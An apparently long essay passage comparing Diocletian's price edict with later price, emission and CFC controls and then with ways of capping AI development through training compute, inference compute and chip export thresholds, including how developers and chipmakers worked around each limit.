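To explain the Egyptian copy, Crawford suggests that a local clerk counted the emperor's years from the Egyptian new year in late August, or that somebody wrote the wrong number. Either is possible. His argument about the time needed to compile the list is strong, but it counts against the neat sequence more than against the usual date. Officials could have started collecting prices in 300, as the papyrus of that April suggests, and finished in November 301. The argument from the wall depends on the masons having carved the laws in the order the emperors issued them, which is likely but not certain.

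If Crawford is right that the compilers did not know about the coming currency decree, they wrote their ceilings in the old money. Within weeks the government halved the number of coins a merchant could lawfully collect for anything sold at its ceiling. The edict would then have failed largely because one part of the government did not know what another was doing, and its collapse would be a poor test of price ceilings in general.

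If the compilers knew about the decree, as Bernier argues, they may have allowed for the revaluation when they set the ceilings, so the decree explains less of the failure. They may also have chosen convenient prices that were still too low. Strobel (2015), in *Die Aufwertung des Jahres 301 n. Chr. und ihre epigraphische Dokumentation*, argues that the emperors knew the revaluation would push prices up and issued the edict to prevent this. If so, they understood the danger quite well but overestimated what a law could do about it.

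The emperors set the limits in denarii and included no rule for adjusting them when the coins changed. They are known to have revised only the chapter on water transport. If anyone had still been trying to enforce the limits, each later cut in the coins' metal content would therefore have widened the gap between the limits and market prices.

### Regions, officials and the death penalty

A single ceiling for each item would have been too crude even for one Egyptian province. Fikhman describes six lists of market prices from the fifth century, in which the price of wheat varies by district and season, even though the districts could ship grain to each other on the Nile. The prices of gold and silver, which are easy to move, varied least. A uniform ceiling on wheat across the whole empire would have had no effect in some places and been ruinous in others.

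The edict was probably ruinous in Nicomedia. Lactantius complains that Diocletian's building works there used up labourers, craftsmen and wagons from whole provinces. The extra workers would have made food expensive, and merchants had little reason to bring more of it because they could not charge for transport. Lactantius may have described his own city accurately and then written as if the whole empire had suffered the same way.

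The edict may have begun as a response to a local problem. Judaism and Rome's *Preamble to Diocletian's 'Edict on Maximum Prices' (AE 1890, 66)* (2022), a commentary that draws heavily on Corcoran, mentions a theory that the trouble lay around Antioch in Syria, where Diocletian was then based. Merchants there may have raised their prices when many soldiers on fixed pay arrived. The theory would fit the preamble's complaints about soldiers. If it is right, the emperors imposed the same ceilings on thousands of towns that had no such trouble.

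Enforcement was just as uneven. Diocletian and Galerius were responsible for enforcing the edict in the east, and Maximian and Constantius in the west. Corcoran concludes that in the west only Maximian made a serious effort, and only in Africa, while Constantius did little. He doubts that the edict circulated widely outside the east. The surviving copies partly support him. The one fragment from Italy is in Greek, so it probably came from Greece later.

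But inscriptions are an unreliable guide to enforcement. As Judaism and Rome notes, archaeologists have found no copy in Syria, although the edict probably came from there. Officials in Antioch almost certainly knew about a law issued so close to them.

Uneven enforcement would have worsened shortages in the provinces that applied the edict strictly. A shipowner carrying oil could sail past a port where officials checked prices and sell in one where they did not, so the strict province would lose oil to the lax one. This may be how the edict could do great damage in a few cities even though much of the empire ignored it.

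Many accounts attribute the edict's failure to a shortage of officials. Ancient History Sourcebook argues that modern governments with millions of employees have failed to control prices, so the small Roman administration had no chance. Lactantius, however, complains that Diocletian chopped the provinces into tiny pieces and burdened each with governors and lesser officials. He was exaggerating, but he is unlikely to have chosen this complaint if his readers seldom saw an official.

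Egypt, at least, already had officials who could check prices. Fikhman notes that the strategus, who ran a district's local administration, had to make the rounds of the markets, and official registers record these visits. An official like this could have enforced a ceiling on wheat or eggs, but not more than 1,400 ceilings, with all their grades of cloth and leather. The government had too few officials to enforce the law it had written, but that doesn't mean it had too few to control any prices.

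If Lactantius meant executions when he wrote about bloodshed, officials did apply the death penalty, at least for a time and over trifles, though many people suppose it was too harsh for them to use. The executions alone could have emptied the markets. A merchant who offered a tunic for sale risked his life if an official disagreed with him about its grade. Hiding the tunic was also a crime, but officials were much less likely to discover it.

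The debased coinage and the uniform price ceilings probably did the most harm, because they gave merchants a reason to break the law. More officials or milder penalties might have changed how merchants broke it, but would not have made it worthwhile to carry grain to a hungry city and sell it at a loss.

### Narrower controls

The cap on the price of cinnabar, which the Romans called minium, had few of these difficulties. The government had to watch one product from one mine, not thousands of sellers or distant provinces, and it had written the maximum price into the contract of the firm that ran the mine. But the contract limited only the price per pound, and nobody tested the product's purity. The contractors therefore evaded the cap, despite close supervision of the price, by putting less cinnabar in each pound.

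Officials and traders in Egypt had been arguing over prices for centuries, usually about a few goods at a time. Traders sometimes fixed prices for their own benefit. In AD 47, the salt merchants of the village of Tebtunis agreed on minimum prices to avoid undercutting one another. They also limited how much salt each merchant could sell to any one wholesaler, who might otherwise have bargained the price down.

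When the state was the buyer, traders could sometimes negotiate. Fikhman describes the minutes of a council meeting in 271 or 272 at Oxyrhynchus, a town in Middle Egypt. Two guilds that made clothing for the state asked for more money, and the council granted part of what they wanted. Officials took the rising cost of raw materials into account when they set the price. The edict gave merchants no comparable way to explain that their costs had gone up.

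Another papyrus, probably from the same town, shows how officials dealt with hidden goods. In 327 an egg-seller swore to sell eggs publicly in the market every day "without intermission", and never "secretly or in my house". Fikhman infers that officials wanted sales in the open because they could not otherwise control the price. The oath obliged the seller to keep selling and to do so in public, which covered the two things the emperors had feared when they issued the edict.

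The promise not to sell eggs at home is the closest this evidence comes to proof of secret trading, because officials would have had little reason to demand it if nobody was doing so. But it dates from 26 years after the edict, and Fikhman cites a similar first-century attempt to keep sales in the open. Egyptian sellers may always have done some of their business in secret, with or without Diocletian's price caps.

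### The guilds' monthly reports

From at least 310 to 359, the guilds of Oxyrhynchus declared prices to the government every month. Clerks in the office of the logistes, a senior city official, prepared the forms by copying the previous month's and leaving blanks for the name of the guild's head, the prices and the signatures. In early declarations, the guilds stated that they were acting on instructions. By 326 the forms no longer included this statement, which suggests that the reports had become routine.

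Scholars took a long time to work out what these documents were. In 1898 the first editor of one divided the Greek words wrongly, so readers concluded that the guild was valuing its stock. For decades only three examples were in print, all assigned to the same day in 338, and Fikhman at first thought they belonged to a temporary local measure. He changed his mind after a declaration from 329 was published. Dozens of related texts have since appeared.

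The guilds were reporting prices for the month just ending. Some historians have thought they were fixing prices for the month ahead, but Fikhman rejects this because the declarations refer to the present month and, where the day survives, are dated the 30th. The guilds mostly reported the prices of what they bought, not what they made. Bakers gave the price of wheat, beer-sellers the price of barley, and potters the price of pitch.

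Fikhman thinks that officials used this information to control prices. If they knew what wheat cost a baker, they could judge whether he was charging too much for bread. That is plausible, but he acknowledges that the papyri give no permitted rate of profit, and the declarations by themselves show only that the government was collecting prices. Later officials certainly used such reports to compile summaries. The six lists from the fifth century cover eleven staples, including wheat, wine, meat and gold, in four-month periods. They were probably sent to Alexandria and then to Constantinople, where the government could use them to set taxes.

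The declarations sometimes specify the origin, size, colour or quality of the goods, as the edict does, and Fikhman believes that the edict's wording influenced them. But the officials who received them had evidently stopped treating the edict's ceilings as law. A declaration of 338 gives the price of wheat as 24 talents an artaba, or 36,000 denarii, more than a hundred times the edict's maximum of about 300. Much of the difference came from changes in the coins, but the guild was still openly reporting to a government office a price that Diocletian had forbidden on pain of death.

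## Controls that held for longer, and why

Diocletian's edict had so many faults that we cannot tell from its failure alone which of them mattered most. Four later controls help to separate them. Two of these, American price control in the Second World War and the official prices of communist Poland, set price ceilings, as the edict did. The other two capped quantities. One limited how much sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain, American coal-fired power stations could emit. Under the other, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans.

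| | US price control, 1942–46 | Polish rationing, 1981–89 | US sulphur dioxide cap, from 1995 | Montreal Protocol, from 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law capped | Most prices, and purchases of scarce goods | Prices, and monthly purchases of meat and other staples | Tons emitted by power stations | Production and consumption of CFCs |
| How officials measured it | Shop checks, business records, coupons | Ration cards and the records of state shops | Meters on chimneys | Reports from producers and customs |
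| Who had to obey | Most businesses and their customers | Almost everyone | 445 generating units in the first year | Governments, and through them producers and traders |
| Evasion found | 167,220 violations in 1945 | Widespread, with no reliable total | Almost none | Large-scale smuggling, later secret production |
| How it ended | Lapsed in June 1946, returned weaker, mostly gone by the end of the year | Government freed food prices in 1989 | Stricter rules overtook it | Still in force |

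### Ceilings, subsidies and coupons

The first general American controls were fairly similar to the edict. In the spring of 1942 the Office of Price Administration, a new federal agency, froze most retail prices at their March levels. But the law exempted foods that accounted for 40 per cent of families' food spending. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumers' Prices in the United States 1942-48* (1949), the exempt prices rose about four times as fast as the controlled ones. Consumer prices overall rose 7.8 per cent in the first year.

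Officials also kept adjusting individual ceilings, on economists' advice, to relieve shortages in particular markets. According to Econlib, the public thought these adjustments unfair. In April 1943 President Roosevelt ordered the agency to "hold the line" on most prices. The agency brought farm prices under control, set many ceilings in dollars and cents, and backed the most important food ceilings with subsidies. Between May 1943 and June 1946 consumer prices rose by only 6.6 per cent, and food prices by less than 2 per cent.

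Subsidies addressed the low returns to sellers that had probably emptied Roman markets. In the example from the first section, suppliers offer 30 units at a ceiling of 30, while buyers want 70. If the government adds 20 per unit to every lawful sale, suppliers receive 50 per unit and offer 50 units. This cuts the shortage from 40 units to 20 and costs the treasury 1,000. The agency also withheld subsidies from slaughterers who broke the meat rules, and its officials thought this one of their most effective means of enforcement.

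Coupons dealt with the rest of the shortage by limiting what people could lawfully buy. If officials issue coupons for only as many units as are on sale, everyone with a coupon can use it. Shopkeepers had to give their suppliers the coupons they collected to get new stock, so a grocer who sold sugar without taking coupons would soon have run out, with no lawful way to restock.

Even with coupons, many people would have paid well over the ceiling price for more than their ration, so criminals stole and counterfeited coupons. By the end of 1945, though, forgery was no longer the main source of illegal sugar. Traders were selling sugar without coupons and letting their stocks run down, apparently because they expected rationing to end before they got into trouble for the missing sugar.

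The government stopped rationing meat on 24 November 1945 but kept the price ceilings. Time magazine, writing about the shortages that followed the end of most rationing, asked what use price control was with "no goods under the price tags". By the spring of 1946, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946* (1946), meat and timber had the most threatening black markets. The agency hired about 350 more meat investigators and brought back limits on slaughtering.

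Sugar was also in very short supply, but it stayed rationed, and officials considered the programme a success. This is weaker evidence for coupons than it seems, because the agency was judging its own work and was penalizing about 1,000 sugar violations a month, slightly more than for meat. Sugar was also easier to track, since most of it passed through a limited number of refineries, whereas a farmer could sell cattle to any slaughterer with cash.

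### How much Americans evaded

In 1945 the agency completed 193,348 investigations and found 167,220 violations. Investigators presumably targeted businesses they suspected, so most businesses may well have been more honest than these figures suggest. An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market research organization, cites the historian Richard Lingeman as reporting that, among businesses overall, the authorities charged one in fifteen with illicit dealing and gave one in five some kind of warning.

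The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who worked in the agency's enforcement department from 1943 to 1945, treated these offences as white-collar crime in *The Black Market* (1952). Businesses overcharged outright, broke record-keeping rules, and disguised overcharges in ways much like those in the first section. Butchers gave short weight, timber mills sold poor grades as better ones, and landlords made new tenants buy the furniture.

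The penalties were moderate. Settlements, judgments and fines in 1945 came to $23.2 million, or about $139 for each violation found, and the agency won roughly one criminal case for every 30 violations. It often sued for three times the overcharge. A penalty of that size makes overcharging unprofitable on average only if the authorities catch more than a third of it, and they can hardly have caught that much across millions of small sales. Patriotism, subsidies and the fear of losing a licence must have been much of the reason the controls held.

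A presidential committee on the cost of living estimated that by 1945 the price index of the Bureau of Labor Statistics was about 5 points too low, mostly because quality had fallen. That was less than 5 per cent, since the index stood above 100. Manufacturers had used cheaper cloth, dropped low-priced lines and cut services, and some sellers had charged illegal prices that they didn't report. Even if the whole error arose after May 1943, consumer prices rose by less than 12 per cent in just over three years.

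The black market seems to have been a small part of the total. In February 1944 Chester Bowles, the head of the agency, put it at 3 to 4 per cent of the average cost of food. He had good reason to choose a low figure, and the black market later got worse. But a committee of the American Statistical Association had reached a similar view in 1943, concluding that unreported overcharging distorted the food index by no more than 2 per cent.

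The controls did worst with household furnishings and clothing, whose prices rose by 24.8 and 22.9 per cent respectively in the same three years, before any allowance for falling quality. Officials had tried to attach ceilings to standard grades and labels, which would have made it harder to sell worse shirts at the old price. The trade objected, and Congress restricted the practice in 1943.

### The end of control

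At the end of June 1946, President Truman vetoed a bill that would have extended price control in a much weaker form, and the country had no price or rent control for 25 days. Congress then restored some controls, but most price ceilings were gone by the end of the year. Consumer prices rose by 17.3 per cent in the nine months to March 1947, and food prices by 30.2 per cent. Rents, which officials still controlled, rose by 0.5 per cent.

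The jump shows that the ceilings had been holding prices down. It also supports Rockoff's argument on Econlib that wartime controls mostly postpone inflation. The delay may have been worthwhile. At the height of the war, military spending took more than 40 per cent of national product, and the government needed to keep prices from rising out of control until factories could return to making civilian goods. In April 1946 more than fifty leading economists, including the free-market economists Frank Knight and Henry Simons, asked Congress to keep the controls for another year. Rockoff concluded in *Drastic Measures* (1984) that "the modern state has the power to control prices", in a passage quoted by FEE, another free-market organization.

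The government had meanwhile reduced the pressure on the ceilings by raising taxes and selling war bonds. Households saved more than 20 per cent of their incomes for three years, and they could not use the money they had put into bonds to bid up the price of beef. Diocletian's government increased the pressure by continuing to issue debased coins without raising the ceilings.

### Few sellers and many dealers

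Galbraith's view that big industrial firms are easier to control has some support from the war. In *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, Rockoff (1981) examined a sample of court cases against large companies and studies by former price officials. He concluded that the giants had complied well, but only because the government was also restricting how they used their goods and bargained over wages. During labour disputes, the government also seized plants, subsidiaries or entire firms, affecting at least a third of the hundred largest corporations.

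A large company that can get a price ceiling raised has less need to break it. When the government relaxed wage controls after the war, large firms pressed for higher ceilings. Several major industries refused to raise pay unless they could also raise prices, and in February 1946 the government gave way. By June, iron and steel prices had risen 11.1 per cent from the month when the industry's wartime hourly pay peaked. The Office of Price Administration calculated that 1.6 per cent would have covered the rise in pay. The agency was defending its record and ignored any fall in output per worker, but the difference is large.

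Concentration among manufacturers also did little to control the people who sold their products. A handful of companies made nearly all American cars, yet the agency found franchised dealers breaking the rules on new ones. One of its main difficulties was that a dealer could sell a new car at the lawful price but offer far too little for the customer's trade-in. Used cars had their own black market, and a grand jury in Detroit indicted 31 people over a scheme that had handled thousands of them.

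Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, found less evasion in Britain than in the United States, which they attribute to more thorough control. British officials regulated every stage of production, restricted the range of products and spent relatively more on enforcement. Under the wartime Utility scheme, for example, clothing and furniture had to meet official specifications, which made it harder to cut quality unnoticed. The statistical evidence is suggestive at best. In both countries, when the authorities brought more cases, prices were lower than the money supply and other conditions would predict, but Mills and Rockoff claim only that this is consistent with their explanation.

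### Polish prices that the government could not raise

Communist Poland had more control over its sellers than either wartime government. The state owned the factories and most of the shops, set their prices and had a large police force. In *Emergency Price Regulation as a Constitutional Problem*, Sitek (2026) compares Poland's rationing under martial law with Diocletian's edict. He argues that Poland's bureaucracy could manage a shortage for years where Rome's could not, but that it never ended the shortage.

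The Polish government knew that food was too cheap. It raised prices in December 1970, and soldiers and police killed more than 40 people in the protests that followed. In June 1976 it announced that meat prices would rise by an average of 69 per cent, then withdrew the plan within a day because of strikes. It began to ration sugar that summer. Another rise in meat prices, in July 1980, set off the strikes from which the trade union Solidarity emerged.

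Meat rationing followed in April 1981. The martial law decree of 12 December 1981 and a statute of January 1982 gave the government wide powers over trade and distribution. Further regulations set monthly quotas for goods such as meat, fats, flour and petrol. An office worker's basic meat ration was about 2.5 kilograms a month. With soldiers on the streets, the government could at last raise food prices, and it more than tripled them on average in February 1982.

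Even so, Polish shops often had too little stock to honour every coupon, so people with coupons still had to queue and could not be sure of getting the goods. They got the rest through friends, workplaces and barter. Farmers were the hardest sellers to supervise because most Polish farmland was still privately owned, and women from the countryside sold veal door to door in the cities. Sitek does not estimate how much trade took place outside the official system, and nobody could have measured it well.

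Sitek concludes from the Roman and Polish cases that people inevitably find informal ways around a price system that works against their interests. The evidence for this is much stronger in the Polish case than in the Roman one. He reads Lactantius as reporting a growth in informal trade, but Lactantius describes none.

The rationing ended in the summer of 1989, when the government freed food prices. Average consumer prices in 1990 were nearly seven times those of 1989. The end of the ceilings contributed to that rise, as did years of deficits and wage increases. Polish price controls lasted for decades, but people still could not buy enough food at the official price. A strong state can keep a control in place because it fears what will happen when the control ends, so a control's survival is weak evidence that it works.

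### A meter on every chimney

In 1990 Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. The cap would eventually fall to 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the stations had emitted in 1980. The first phase began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units, at 110 power stations, and most other sizeable fossil-fuel units joined in 2000. Each year the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the units' owners a fixed number of allowances, nearly all of them free. Each allowance permitted one ton of emissions, and owners could use it, sell it or save it for a later year.

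Instruments on the chimneys measured the concentration of sulphur dioxide and the flow of gas, and the owner used these readings to calculate the tons emitted every hour. If an instrument failed, the owner had to fill in the missing hours with an estimate that became less favourable the longer and more often the instrument was out, so failures cost the owner money. An engineer could also check the results against the sulphur content of the coal, since most of that sulphur either goes up the chimney or ends up in the plant's waste.

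After each year ended, the EPA compared each unit's emissions with its allowances. An owner who was short owed $2,000 a ton, adjusted for inflation since 1990, and had to give up the same number of allowances from the next year. The penalty was automatic, so the EPA didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to cheat.

Some owners volunteered extra units for the first phase, which brought the total to 445. In 1995 every unit held enough allowances to cover its emissions. Together they emitted 5.3 million tons, although they had received allowances for 8.7 million. Compliance stayed close to 100 per cent in later years. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that power stations' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while the electricity they made from coal rose by a quarter.

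Obeying the cap was also much cheaper than most people had expected. After Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, freight rates fell, and power stations far from Wyoming could afford its low-sulphur coal. In the first few years an allowance usually cost between about $70 and $200, which was roughly what a polluter would gain by emitting one more ton. With a penalty of more than $2,000 a ton, cheating would have been foolish even if the EPA had caught only one offender in ten.

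The incentive to cheat grew in 2005, when power companies expected stricter rules and the price of an allowance briefly passed $1,500. The penalty was about $3,000 a ton, only twice as much. If companies had a better than even chance of hiding their emissions, some would have saved money by doing so. They kept complying, which suggests that the meters mattered at least as much as the size of the fine.

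The weak point was that owners could choose which units took part. Juan-Pablo Montero found in *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1999) that they tended to volunteer units whose emissions had already fallen below the level used to calculate their allowances. The owners received spare allowances for reductions they would have made anyway, and could sell them to someone who wanted to pollute. This was legal, and metering emissions could not have prevented it.

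The US cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations stayed in force, but other rules came to limit emissions more tightly. In 2008 a court rejected the government's plan to tighten the trading system, and the EPA then moved to separate limits for each state. By 2010 power stations were emitting about 5 million tons, far below the national cap, and in 2012 an allowance sold for less than a dollar.

### Smuggled CFCs

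The Montreal Protocol made CFC consumption fairly simple to measure. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports, minus exports, so officials could count at factories and ports instead of tracking millions of refrigerators. Only five American companies made CFCs when governments signed the treaty, and one, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market. Rich countries agreed to stop nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for by richer countries helped their factories convert.

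The different deadlines created an opening for smugglers. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and factories in Russia, China and India still made it. The United States also taxed the gas, at $5.35 a pound in 1995, so smuggling in an ordinary 30-pound cylinder avoided about $160 in tax. Estimates of the illegal trade in the mid-1990s were often around 20,000 tonnes a year worldwide, and customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value. These estimates are rough because they rest largely on seizures and gaps in trade records.

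Many smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled. Recycled CFCs were still legal to trade, and a laboratory could not easily tell well-cleaned old gas from new. Under Diocletian, sellers of Tarsus linen could similarly mislabel its grade whenever an official could not judge it.

CFC smuggling to rich countries declined as governments acted against both the export and the import of the chemicals. In 1997 they agreed to require licences for imports and exports, so that officials could compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. Russia closed its CFC factories by the end of 2000 with money from foreign donors. The market for smuggled CFC-12 was also disappearing, because more of the old cars that used it went to the scrapyard each year and new ones used a different gas.

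### The gas that should not have been there

Countries' reports under the treaty later failed to reveal a much more serious violation. CFC-11 had been widely used to make insulating foam, and countries had reported almost no new production since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have slowly declined. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) used air samples from around the world to show that emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012. Leaks from old foam could hardly explain so large an increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

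Measurements from remote places showed how much CFC-11 had entered the air, but only roughly where it came from. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. They combined the readings with models of the wind and traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the alternatives.

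China stepped up its inspections, and emissions of the gas soon fell. Montzka and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes in one year, to about 52,000, roughly their level before the increase. The violation had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. Rigby's team could also account for only about half of the worldwide rise, because many other industrial regions had no suitable monitoring stations nearby.

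Monitoring eventually succeeded in this episode, but the culprits were not the big chemical companies that had once made CFCs. The gas is not especially hard to make, and small producers could supply it to scattered foam factories that their own government was not watching closely. The industry had been concentrated when the treaty began, but the ban gave newcomers a reason to enter.

### What the lasting controls had in common

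In three of the four cases, someone who broke the rules left a trace in a second set of figures. American grocers who sold sugar without collecting coupons ran short of them. A power station's meter readings had to be consistent with the coal it burned, and secret CFC-11 emissions showed up in air samples on the other side of the world. In the fourth case, a Roman merchant and customer could agree on a price above the ceiling without leaving such a trace.

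The more successful controls also became easier to obey, at least for a time. American households saved more of their money, power stations found cheaper clean coal, and car makers switched to another gas. In Poland, by contrast, incomes kept growing while the shops had little to sell, so people were increasingly tempted to trade unofficially. None of these governments relied on penalties nearly as harsh as Diocletian's. They could often take away something people wanted to keep, such as a subsidy, a licence or next year's allowances.

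The number of people a control binds matters less consistently. The sulphur dioxide programme had only a few hundred units to monitor and saw almost no evasion. This fits Galbraith's argument well, but the case was unusually easy because power stations are impossible to hide. American price control bound most of the country's businesses and still held for more than three years. In Poland the state was the dominant seller, yet an unofficial market flourished. CFCs were made at first by a few large producers and later by small secret ones.

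Good measurement didn't guarantee success either. Polish officials knew what the state shops sold and at what price, but the government was too afraid of its citizens to set prices high enough to fill the shelves.

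## Choosing what to cap

The sulphur dioxide cap was easy to enforce partly because Congress limited the gas that did the harm, and meters could measure it. People worry that AI systems will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that humans will lose control of them, but nobody can measure these dangers with a meter. A regulator therefore has to cap something countable and hope that the danger rises and falls with it.

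| What the law caps | Who can count it | How well it tracks the danger | What people would do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute | The developer; roughly, the data centre's owner | Fairly well until about 2024, less well since | Use better methods, or spend more on inference |
| Number and speed of chips | Chip makers, customs officers, inspectors | Loosely, but it limits every use | Buy chips designed just under the line, or rent |
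| Compute spent on inference | The data centre's operator | Well for armies of AI agents, badly for a few dangerous answers | Relabel the work, or run models elsewhere |
| Price of compute or model use | Tax officials, from invoices | Badly | Use their own chips |
| Measured capability | Testers with access to the model | As well as the tests do | Make the model look weaker |

### Total training compute

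A developer can work out the size of a training run before starting it. An ordinary language model needs roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Someone with access to the data centre can check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

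Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for using training compute as the measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that it rises with a model's capabilities and risks, and that developers know it early and outsiders can verify it. But they defended it only as a first filter, with models above the threshold undergoing closer testing to help decide which restrictions they needed. A cap needs a more accurate measure, because a filter that catches a harmless model only delays its developer with paperwork and tests, while a cap stops anyone from building it.

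Training compute used to be a good guide because, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), developers improved their models mainly by making pretraining bigger, which took scarce chips and energy that governments could track. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", formulas that roughly predict a model's performance from the resources that go into it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pretraining.

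Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to rely on. Small new models kept outperforming large old ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters and, by the formula above, about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker added that nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and that techniques applied after pretraining could greatly improve a model with very little compute.

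Heim and Koessler also called compute an imperfect proxy and wanted other measures alongside it, so the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. But recent evidence favours Hooker, at least on the size of a single training run. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California and New York use that figure to define a frontier model. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

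In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN points out that Anthropic's disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which is a problem for proposed treaties that monitor only large clusters of chips. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that "most" models could still exclude Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable. If so, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover the leading models but miss many close behind them.

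Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects compute per run to become a worse measure. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his December article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports his view that a developer might soon stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and making synthetic training data. A company short of chips would therefore progress more slowly, even if a limit on the size of each run hardly affected it.

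### Where the work goes under a training limit

A developer at the limit would gain more from another unit of training than the unit costs. The same gap exists in any capped market, but here the developer can often get some of the benefit legally by using its chips for something the law does not count. It will keep doing so until the extra benefit no longer covers the cost.

If the law limits only pretraining, the obvious substitute is reinforcement learning. The developer has a pretrained model attempt problems in mathematics or programming many times, and adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. Labs turned to this method without any legal limit, because they were getting less from bigger pretraining runs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.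 This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with the labs' growing use of reinforcement learning.

Lawmakers can close this route by counting both stages, as California does. Developers then have more reason to spend compute on inference. A model can use it to write out a longer chain of reasoning, or to produce a hundred answers and pick the best. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest that developers use as a test, a hundredfold increase in inference compute has typically raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 per cent.

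The compute this takes depends on how many questions the model has to answer. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With a hundred times as much reasoning, the answer needs 2 × 10^16. A million such answers would take 2 × 10^22, or 0.2 per cent of a training run of 10^25 FLOP, while a billion would take twice as much compute as the training run itself. A company with a mass market would therefore need a great deal of compute for the substitute, but a laboratory that wants to solve a few hard research problems, or someone planning a cyberattack, would need little.

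Inference can also produce training data. A developer can have a model generate millions of solutions, discard the wrong ones and train the next model on the rest. The final run may be small even though the data took a lot of compute to produce, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count that compute towards the total. An inspector then has to trace where the training data came from, which is harder if it was distilled from another company's model.

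### The number and speed of chips

A limit on chips restricts every use at once, so no one has to decide what counts as training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few firms are involved in making them.

The drawback of capping chips is that their owner can use them for almost anything. The same thousand chips can forecast the weather, serve a chatbot or train a model that helps people make weapons. Better algorithms also let the owner do more each year with the same chips. A chip limit is therefore an imprecise way to slow dangerous work, and it slows harmless work too.

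Governments also have to define which chips a rule covers, and chip designers read the definition. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The speed of that exchange matters when thousands of chips train one model. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a data exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

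Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later adapted the much more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. The H800 had more than three times the rule's TPP threshold, but it was legal because its data rate was below the rule's other threshold.

The bureau rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the rule. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to discourage buyers from assembling many small chips in place of a few large ones. Some chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more also needed a licence.

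Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, only about 15 per cent of an H100's, so it was poor at training. But it had 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and could read from memory about a fifth faster. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, so the H20 was quite good at inference. The rule measured what mattered most for training, just as labs were starting to rely more on inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but that summer it allowed sales to resume.

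The current rule, from January 2026, also takes memory into account. To be eligible for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and read its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. This time a chip already on the market meets both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,912 and reads its memory at about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

A per-chip threshold rewards designers for landing just under it. If officials instead allotted each buyer a total amount of TPP, designers would gain nothing by cutting a chip's TPP from 2,400 to 2,368. They would still improve whatever the formula left out, as they did with memory. Rome's cinnabar contractors did the opposite and skimped on what nobody measured.

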